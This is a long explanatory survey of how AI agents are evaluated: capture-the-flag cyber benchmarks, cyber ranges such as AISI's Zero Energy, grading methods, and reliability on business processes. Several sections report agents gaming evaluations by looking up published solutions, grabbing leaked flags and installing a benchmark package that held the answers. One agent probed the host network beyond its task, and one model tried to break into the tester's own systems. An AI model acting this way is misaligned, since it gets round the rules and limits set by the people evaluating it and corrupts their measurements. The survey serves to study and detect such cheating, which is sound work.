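# Evaluating AI agents beyond capture-the-flag tests: cyber capability and the completion of business processes

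## Capture-the-flag tests, task-specific agents and business processes

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling software tools over many steps. It might read a file, run a command and use the result to choose its next step, and it can continue for a long time without supervision. People test agents for different reasons. Some want to know how much damage a hacker could do with a model, and they have usually used capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are security exercises that end when the solver finds a secret piece of text. Others have built an agent to handle refunds or sort security alerts, and they want to know whether it does that job properly every time. A good CTF score is only weak evidence that an agent will handle refunds reliably.

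### How an automated test of an agent works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a set of 40 hacking tasks for language models, describes an agent as a simple loop of three steps. First, the model reads its memory and writes a response that contains an action, such as a command for a computer to run. Next, the software around the model executes the action and collects the output. Finally, the software adds the output to the memory. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The Cybench agent's memory held the original instructions and the last three exchanges, so the model lost anything older unless it had copied it forward into its notes.

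The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, passes results back to it and sets its limits. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a fuller terminal or a web search tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than it had with the basic harness and GPT-4o did worse. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as the AI company Anthropic notes in its engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

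Each test has a task, which consists of a starting situation, an instruction and a rule for deciding what counts as success. The tester builds an environment for the agent to act in, such as an isolated computer with a few files or a company database of invented customers. A run is one attempt at one task, starting from a fresh copy of that environment so that nothing left over from earlier runs can affect the result. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs.

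While the agent works, the testing software logs every message, tool call and result, in order, in a record called the trace. If the job involves serving somebody, a second language model, called a simulated user, usually plays the customer or employee. When the run ends, a grader scores it. The grader can be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key or look up a row in a database. Code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. The grader can also be another language model working from written criteria, known as an LLM judge. It handles free text better, but its verdicts can vary between readings, so testers have to check them against those of human experts. Human experts can also grade runs themselves, but they are slow and expensive. The tester repeats this process over many tasks, often with several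 runs of each, and adds up the results.

Graders can check the agent's trace or the state of its environment after it stops, and the two can give different results. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if the airline's database now contains a reservation.

Graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher at Anthropic found several faults, including that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

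### The captured flag as a measure of skill

Capture-the-flag began as a contest for human security enthusiasts, and the first well-known one took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. AI testers mostly borrow a format in which the organisers set a series of separate puzzles. Each puzzle is a program, website or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness. A player who exploits the weakness can read a hidden string of text, the flag, and submit it for points. The puzzles cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and forensics.

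One flag in the Cybench set is "hkcert22{mistakes-off-the-page}". An agent scores 1 if it submits exactly that string and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to read a report or judge whether the break-in was good enough. The flag is evidence of a break-in because it is long and odd enough to be hard to guess, and because the puzzle's author meant it to be reachable only by exploiting a specific weakness.

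The verdict on an open-ended security investigation, by contrast, may depend on the grader's judgment, how the investigator writes up the work, or how much credit a partial finding deserves, as Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLSD*. They also point out that CTF tasks are reproducible, so a tester can give the same puzzle and answer key to many agents or people and compare them directly.

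Competitions also record how long human teams take to solve each puzzle. Zhang and colleagues used the fastest team's time to measure difficulty, and their 40 tasks ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the best models of 2024 solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Policymakers can understand this result far more easily than a success rate alone. When they wanted finer detail, Zhang and colleagues split a task into smaller questions, each with its own answer, such as which file leaks the password, and gave partial credit.

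By August 2026, CTF benchmarks had become "a central testbed" for comparing cyber agents, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). The paper's main concern is that matching flags can also credit an agent that took a shortcut. In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular's benchmark of June 2026, agents face real phones, databases and network equipment with no planted weakness, but every challenge still measures success by a hidden flag or a similar marker that appears only when the agent reaches the security objective. Irregular, which supplies such tests to AI laboratories, kept the flag but dropped nearly everything else about the CTF format, which suggests that it is hard to find another proof of success that is as clear and as easy to check.

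### Work that ends in a record

A business process is a recurring sequence of work with rules, records and an intended result. Organisations run on them, and most are dull.

Monitoring software might raise a security alert because an employee's account has logged in from two distant countries within an hour. Someone has to pull the login records and find out whether the employee was travelling or whether the company's network setup makes the location look wrong. Then they have to decide whether an intruder has the account, lock it or leave it alone, and close the alert with a reason that a colleague can follow later. Unlike a capture-the-flag test, this process has no secret string to find at the end. The right outcome depends on the facts, so closing an alert as harmless can be correct in one case and a serious mistake in another. The alert's final status can also be the same whether someone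 investigated it carefully or closed it unread. Attackers may also plant false evidence. Golinelli and colleagues describe how an attacker could forge a log entry marking a problem as already fixed, so that an agent reading the log drops the investigation.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks. In one, an employee asks for access to an internal application, and the agent must check the employee's role, existing access and approvals before granting or escalating the request. If it grants the request, it must actually give the employee the right level of access, not just say that it has, and it must leave everyone else's permissions unchanged.

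A task-specific agent is one that an organisation builds to do a single defined job. It usually runs on a general-purpose model that anybody can rent, to which the organisation adds instructions, its own policies, a few tools and a set of permissions. The same model could run both a shop's refund agent and a research laboratory's CTF-solving agent, which is one reason people are tempted to apply a score from one setting to the other.

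### Capability and reliable completion

An evaluation can measure what a model could do in a cyber operation if a skilled person got the most out of it, or whether a particular agent reliably finishes the work its owner built it for. The two are easy to confuse because both results tend to be reported as a percentage of tasks passed.

Cyberattacks and business processes call for different measures of success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs at a task, and the runs are independent. Over three runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Researchers call the first quantity pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single run. An attacker can often try again, so anyone worried about attacks should care a lot about pass@k, though not exclusively,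 since a failed attempt can set off an alarm. A shop handling refund requests gets one run per customer and needs every run to succeed, so pass^k matters more to it.

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be very large. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, each of their tasks 20 times. It succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and all 20 times on 11%. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would greatly overestimate how reliably the model does office work.

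The test conditions differ too. To find out what a model is capable of, testers remove whatever might hold it back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the experiments it reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and it warns that the results therefore don't describe the models as the public gets them. To find out whether an agent does its job, testers want it to behave roughly as it does in production, as Anthropic advises, with the same limits and instructions. A score from the first kind of test therefore can't be used in place of a score from the second, even when the model is identical.

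In 2026, governments moved with some urgency to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave US agencies 60 days from 2 June to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The process must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. On 3 August, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the tests were ready, though the official gave no immediate details of what they would measure. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still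 not published the framework. Other official testing is more open. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) through NIST, the US standards agency. It covers, among other things, how well the model turns a given software flaw into a working attack.

AI laboratories ask the same question about their own models before release. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular names OpenAI and Anthropic among the laboratories that use its tests to answer it.

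Whoever deploys an agent has to check that it is reliable. Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, tests it on three criteria, which Anthropic reports as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". None of these criteria measures the limits of what the model could do.

### The reports of July 2026

In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the strongest models were passing so many tasks on older cyber benchmarks that their scores no longer distinguished them from one another. Testers call such benchmarks saturated. The tasks were isolated, such as a staged hacking puzzle or an already fixed flaw.

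Much of the strongest language in the article comes from David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-driven attacks on clients' own systems to find their weaknesses (SecurityWeek, *Kevin Mandia's Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding*). Slater told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless", and that Armadin's agents had surpassed every one of them within four weeks. A company in that business gains if customers stop trusting public tests. The four-week figure also reflects Armadin's extra training and human expertise, so it doesn't show what any model can do without them. A follow-up, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), quotes Amin Karbasi of Cisco on "a crisis in benchmarking" in the same week that Cisco presented its own security models and a new in-house benchmark to measure them. It also quotes the head of EquiStamp,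 which sells evaluations, on how expensive a harder test would be, because information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Vendors aren't the only source for the basic claim. Axios also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Cruder evidence soon followed. Days before the White House settled its tests, Rozen notes, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. By December, AISI was reporting that two models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Slater had complained in July that testers were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, but that gap has since narrowed.

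However, nearly all the current work to improve evaluations is on measuring capability. The new benchmarks that Axios lists, from Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI, measure offensive operations. A company that wants an agent to handle its security alerts can learn from them that the underlying model knows a great deal about breaking into computers. The company still has to test the agent on alerts to find out whether it will close them correctly.

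## What a captured flag shows and what it leaves out

Most public evidence about how well AI agents can hack still consists of captured flags. A captured flag proves that the agent ended up with the right string. Testers have to examine the rest of the run to know whether the agent also broke in, and until recently few did.

### How Cybench scores a run

Cybench was released in 2024 and its original results are outdated, but researchers still reuse its 40 tasks. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page that asks for one-time passwords. It gets a copy of the website's source code, while the live site runs on a separate server. The copy contains only a dummy flag, so the agent has to use what it learns from the code to get the real flag from the live site.

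Zhang and colleagues gave an agent a point if it submitted the correct flag or if the flag merely appeared in the output of one of its commands. An agent that found the weakness but ran out of steps while writing the attack scored 0, the same as an agent that made no progress.

The optional subtasks recover some of that detail. Testers can leave them out or ask them in order, in which case the questions also work as hints. GPT-4o scored 4 out of 5 on the login task because it captured the flag but gave a wrong answer about which file contained the weakness. The top model depended on the scoring method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured the most flags without hints, 7 out of 40. OpenAI's o1-preview captured only 4 but answered the largest share of subtasks correctly, 46.8%.

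The benchmark left plenty of room for better models to score higher. No model could carry out the attack in the hardest task, a cryptography puzzle called Robust CBC, even when the subtasks pointed to the method.

### Scores near the ceiling

Cybench left room for higher scores for about two years. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of the 35 Cybench tasks tested. In 2026 Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark "saturated", according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which adds that Anthropic computed the figure without auditing the transcripts.

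The security company CrowdStrike calls a saturated benchmark "little more than a threshold test" in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*. A pass still shows that a model meets the threshold, but not by how much the model exceeds it.

Saturation also depends on how much time and money the tester allows. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tested six of the strongest models available in mid-2026 and capped spending at $3 per attempt. The median model recovered the flag in only 36% of its Cybench runs. A score near 100% therefore shows what a strong model can do under generous limits, and tight limits can still produce a low score.

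### Knowing about security and doing it

Flag tasks are good at separating agents that can act from models that can only answer questions. CAIBench combines several kinds of test, including thousands of multiple-choice questions about security and several sets of flag tasks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that models scored roughly 70% to 89% on most of the knowledge tests and 20% to 50% on most of the practical ones.

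The small open model Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 scored almost the same on the question set CyberMetric, at 88% and 87%, but GPT-5 solved 28% of the tasks on Cybench while Qwen3-32B solved 10%. Both are 2025 models. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose own models do well in the comparison, but the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 doesn't depend on those models.

### What flag tasks leave out

Real attackers rarely stop at the first machine they break into. They look around, collect passwords and move to other machines until they reach something valuable. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues) examines how much of this work is covered by six benchmarks for AI penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems to find their weaknesses). The researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad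 aims called tactics. Five of the benchmarks came with enough description to match their tasks to the catalogue, and the researchers mapped the sixth, MHBench, themselves.

| Benchmark | Kind of target | Getting in (3 tactics) | After getting in (4 tactics) | Moving between machines alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | CTF-style machines | 69% | 15% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | Competition puzzles | 7% | 25% | 0% |
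| 3CB | About one machine per task | 13% | 33% | 7% |
| GoAD | Simulated Windows company network | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | Small network | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| MHBench | Ten networks of 25 to 50 machines | 17% | 42% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of each benchmark's tasks, and they don't add up to 100 because seven other tactics can occur at several points in an attack. Moving between machines accounts for at most 11% of any benchmark's tasks, and the benchmark made of competition puzzles has no such tasks. Missotten and colleagues contrast this with an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on such movement. The contrast is only suggestive, because the estimate comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online, and a share of time isn't directly comparable to a share of tasks. The zeros are stronger evidence of what the benchmarks leave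 out.

A benchmark can also test every stage of an attack separately without showing how hard it is to complete them in sequence. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study in which agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack but completed the whole attack unaided less than 6% of the time. This gap is roughly what one would expect, since an agent with a 41% chance at each of three independent stages would complete all three about 7% of the time. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better on cyber ranges, the simulated networks built to test complete attacks, but a set of single puzzles couldn't have shown that.

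An agent given a flag task also knows that there is a weakness to find, which it wouldn't know about a real system. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people from the security company Ethiack, points out that a penetration tester faces a noisy target and has to decide where to look and which leads are real. The client then needs to know which problems are serious. A flag score doesn't penalise false alarms or measure how well the agent judges severity. Happe and Cito's *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) adds that the mix of puzzles doesn't match penetration testing well. Penetration testers seldom do forensics, for example, because organisations usually give that work to specialists.

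Capturing a flag also doesn't require the agent to repair anything. CAIBench includes an attack-and-defence contest, in which each side runs the same vulnerable services and has to fix its own while attacking the opponent's. A team earns 100 or 200 points for a captured flag and 13 points for each round in which its services stay up, and it loses points if they break. An agent that closes a hole by switching off the website therefore loses points, a mistake that an ordinary flag task would not detect.

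Finally, a captured flag doesn't show whether the agent caused damage. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the target machine shut down but the agent kept going on the computer that hosted the test. It scanned the local network and started probing other systems until the researchers noticed and stopped it. Britain's AI Security Institute reports a worse case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. Neither source reports any harm, but a scorer that checks only for a flag would give both runs a 0, the same score as a run in which the agent gave up.

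### Partial credit

Al-Kaswan and colleagues mainly wanted to solve the problem that nearly every run on a hard task scores 0. In early trials of DeepRed, their benchmark of ten vulnerable machines, no agent captured the final flag on any machine, so a flag score would have made every model look equally incapable.

They instead divided each challenge into checkpoints taken from published solutions, such as finding a service, recovering a password or getting a first foothold. One language model condenses the trace of a run, which can be very long, and a second decides which checkpoints the agent reached. On this measure, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 35% and the weakest of the ten models averaged 5%. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so 35% wasn't the best AI could do even at the time.

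Awarding partial credit requires the human judgment that flags were meant to remove, so the researchers tested how well people and models agreed on it. Four raters graded 60 traces, with two raters per trace. They agreed with one another at 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best pair of models, one summarizing the traces and the other judging them, agreed with the human raters almost as well, at 0.72. But when a different model wrote the summaries, the same judge scored −0.26, worse than chance, presumably because the summaries had lost or garbled the evidence. Anyone using this method would have to repeat the human check with their own models.

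The checkpoints for each challenge also follow one published route to the flag, so on a task with several routes, an agent could lose marks for finding a better one. As far as the researchers could tell, each of the ten challenges had only one route.

### Checking where the flags came from

An agent can also get too much credit for a correct flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes CTF-Abacus, an auditing system built by a team based mainly at New York University. The team applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a set from the training site Hack The Box. The models recovered 1,056 flags.

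CTF-Abacus first arranges the agent's actions in a single sequence, pairing each with its result. It labels every step with a stage of a penetration test, from gathering information through looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. It then looks for the first appearance of the flag and the first step at which the agent actually exploited the target. It reads the flag's first appearance directly from the log, along with whether the text came from the target, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. Identifying the first actual exploit takes judgment, so two language models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, assess it separately.

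A solve counts as genuine if the exploit came before the flag. If the target returned the flag without a prior exploit, the trace doesn't demonstrate an attack. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. Human experts judged the 127 cases in which the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning. They concluded that the model had properly worked out the answer in 115 cases and recalled it from training in 9. Of the remaining three flags, one had leaked from the run's own context, one was a lucky guess, and one remained unclear.

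Security researchers also re-judged a sample of 92 traces without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the solves it had labeled genuine and 86.7% of those where it had found no exploit. The system is therefore a little less reliable when it labels a solve a shortcut than when it labels one genuine.

Depending on the benchmark, the audit found evidence of the exploit behind 62% to 87% of the recovered flags. Over all four, the figure was 72.9%. Another 10.9% were the answers that models had worked out in their reasoning, and 16.2% had neither kind of support. Counting only flags with a visible exploit lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. (These look like percentage points of all runs, since the audit struck out 27% of the flags.)

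That correction is probably too harsh, because it also excludes answers that experts accepted as properly solved. A model that solves a cryptography puzzle by reasoning alone has still solved it. The 16.2% is a better estimate of how many flags were undeserved, though the rate ranges from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench.

The tasks had left most of these flags where the agent could come across them. This happened in 151 cases, compared with 17 in which the agent recalled the answer or looked it up online. For example, all six models recovered the flag in Robust CBC, a puzzle that had once taken the best human team almost 25 hours. None of them carried out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. From the scores alone, this would have looked like a remarkable advance in cryptography.

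The audit also changed which models came out ahead. The team measured the correlation between the ranking by flags and the ranking by proven exploits, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box tasks. With only six models, a few swaps can change the correlation a lot, so it may not be a reliable guide to exact positions. Still, a small lead on a flag leaderboard may disappear when someone reads the traces.

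Nothing quick seems to replace reading the runs. The team tried a simple detector that looked at the command that produced the flag, but it raised an alarm on 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of legitimate analysis in one run and reveal the answer by luck in another.

Faulty test setups explain some of the shortcuts. In both runs that the team describes at length, the agent couldn't connect to the target, so it couldn't have solved the task honestly. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then found the organisers' published solution online. The other, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from its reasoning.

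### Old puzzles and live competitions

A trace audit can miss what testers call contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a puzzle's solution during training. If the model then carries out the attack step by step, the trace shows a genuine exploit, even though the model didn't have to discover anything. One way to avoid this is to use unpublished puzzles.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in five live competitions during 2025. Its software entered all the agents as one team and submitted only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so that the agents didn't distort the human rankings. Each combination of model and agent had up to three attempts per puzzle. On average, they solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, which reuses puzzles from 2017 to 2023.

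The difference may come from contamination, from harder live puzzles, or from both. The competitions had broadly similar difficulty ratings, but Lee and colleagues consider those ratings crude and say that they can't separate the two causes. The models tested (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now old. They ranked in the same order on both sets, even though scores were higher on the reused puzzles.

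Looking up answers during the test is a separate problem that is easier to prove. When the researchers gave one agent a web search tool, its score on the old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which included the flags.

### Three counts of cheating

How often agents do this kind of thing is hard to determine. Three published measurements range from 0.3% to 37.1%, and they mostly count different things.

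The lowest figure comes from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester implemented it. The highest figure comes from Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode. AISI's figures lie in between, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them by model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

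| | CAISI | AISI | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | At least 11, none newer than GPT-5 | 5 | 22 |
| Tasks | 40 from Cybench | AISI's own cyber tasks | 23 from Cybench, medium difficulty |
| Stated rule against looking up answers | No | Tasks had explicit rules | No, in the baseline |
| What counted | Flags captured by finding answers online | Any attempt to break the rules or leave the task's scope | Looking for published solutions, or searching the test system for the answer |
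| Counted as a share of | All logs | All runs | Successful runs |
| Result | At least 0.3% | 7.8% to 14.1% | 37.1% (78 of 210) |
| Audit | AI reviewer; people confirmed each success | AI monitor, tested on known examples | AI judge, pattern search, second look by the judge, human review |

Calculating the figures on a similar basis narrows the gap. About 15% of baseline runs (78 of 506) ended in a cheated pass, the nearest equivalent to CAISI's 0.3%. If failed attempts are also counted, baseline agents tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks, the nearest equivalent to AISI's 7.8% to 14.1%.

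The remaining differences have several plausible causes. CAISI searched old logs and found only four successes of this kind, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among the newest models it had. Its agents had to improvise web searches with general programming tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. CAISI also counted only successes, although it noticed that failed attempts were much more common. Every model it checked had tried guessing a flag at least once, and no guess worked.

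Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a strict warning that listed the forbidden shortcuts, cheating attempts fell from 33.0% of tasks to 8.5%, which is within AISI's range. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 11 cheated passes to none. But eight models still got at least one pass by cheating, and some models that had previously searched the web began looking for the answer inside the test system.

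The 37.1% figure includes any pass in which the agent looked for a published solution, even if it would have solved the puzzle anyway. In the baseline, GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks, only 2 of them cleanly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. With a mild instruction not to cheat, the same model passed 11 tasks, 9 of them cleanly. The researchers ran each task only once and estimate that chance can shift a model's total by about four tasks. Even allowing for that, GPT-5.4 could evidently have solved many of these puzzles without cheating in the baseline. Across all models, the raw baseline pass rate was 41.5%, while the clean rate was 26.1% in the baseline and 34.4% under the strict warning. Cheating therefore probably inflated the baseline pass rate by closer to 7 percentage points than 15.

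### Reading the transcripts

Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. AISI found that models described their own attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of the actions in question. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published figures include no successful cheating.

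Most testers don't have time to read every run by hand. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using language models to find suspicious runs and people to confirm them. It advises starting with model reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover a case that nobody flagged. CAISI's model reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI told them the intended solution. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models to even out individual mistakes.

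CAISI also recommends making cheating harder. Testers can remove leftover answers from the environment and restrict internet access. Agents also use the internet to install software and read manuals, so instead of cutting it off completely, CAISI now limits access in its cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. The instructions should state every rule the tester means to enforce and no others. A run that breaks those rules should fail even if the flag is right, because otherwise the models that ignore the rules get the best scores.

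Few developers seem to audit their cyber results for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the published reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate cyber capabilities, and none of the four reported doing so.

### Why testers still use flags

Flag tasks remain cheap to run because a program can check the answer immediately. DeepRed tested ten models on ten machines for about $70, including the cost of a judge. Testing on a realistic target costs more, and experts must decide whether each reported weakness is real.

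Fixed task sets also allow comparisons over time. Cybench's tasks haven't changed since 2024, so the rise from 17.5% to nearly 100% reflects a large improvement in what agents can do, even if some flags were undeserved and the harnesses differed. A benchmark that replaces its puzzles every few months avoids contamination but loses that continuity. Lee and colleagues recommend using both, with live puzzles as the main evidence and fixed sets as a supplement.

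Capture-the-flag tests are most defensible today as a first screen. If a model fails easy flag tasks in a working environment with a reasonable budget, a tester can put off the expensive trials. If it passes, the tester has a reason to run them, after checking a sample of the traces to make sure the agent didn't find the flag without solving the task.

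## Tests on simulated company networks and real software

Evaluators usually move a model that does well on flag tasks to a cyber range, which tests whether it can sustain an attack through dozens of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that such an attack can take human experts weeks. AISI's self-contained tasks, by contrast, were becoming too easy. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest, which take a human expert roughly eight hours or more.

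### How a range test works

The tester first builds the network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated administrator workstation, and automated protection on individual machines.

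The tester then decides where the agent starts. On AISI's two earlier ranges, the agent already has a foothold inside the network, so success there doesn't show that it could have broken in. On Zero Energy, AISI meant the agent to start on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it.

The agent also needs a goal that a tester can check. On Zero Energy, it had to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a protected secret belonging to the administrator's account. The secret is a string, much like a flag, but the agent has to get through a company's defences to reach it.

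Testers limit each run to a budget, often counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on its range "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. A failed run at that budget doesn't show that the model would fail with a larger one.

If the designers planned a route through the network, they can record how many of its steps the agent completed as well as whether it finished. The Last Ones has 32 such steps. Zero Energy has no planned route, so there is no ready-made list of steps to count. Its main results are whether the agent reached the goal, how long it took and what it cost.

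### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

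At success rates like these, two equally capable models given ten runs each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped it.

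GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some coverage compared this with five months of human work, which Thesis9 points out was spent building the range rather than completing it.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, so the result doesn't guarantee future success. But luck can't plausibly explain 23 successes in a row on a range where the previous model never succeeded. AISI hadn't planted a weakness, so the agents had to find one. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen agents do on its earlier ranges.

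AISI lists many limits on the result. The models' safeguards were off, and although protective software ran automatically, no security team, human or AI, was there to notice an intruder and respond. Zorz adds that AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

The most awkward limitation is that a configuration error let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The agents still had no login details, but AISI treats the test as one of assumed compromise, in which the attacker already has a foothold. The Zero Energy results are therefore strong evidence that these models can take over a well-built network once they can reach its internal services, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The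 next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately.

Lack of internet access also held the models back, and a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their results. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

### One model on three kinds of test

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy but failed most of the hardest tests from another company, Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's scores on three test suites with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the agent must plan and carry out an attack and recover from setbacks. FrontierCyber, the benchmark built on real products, has 226 challenges, which Irregular sorts into four tiers by expected difficulty.

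| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading defences | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

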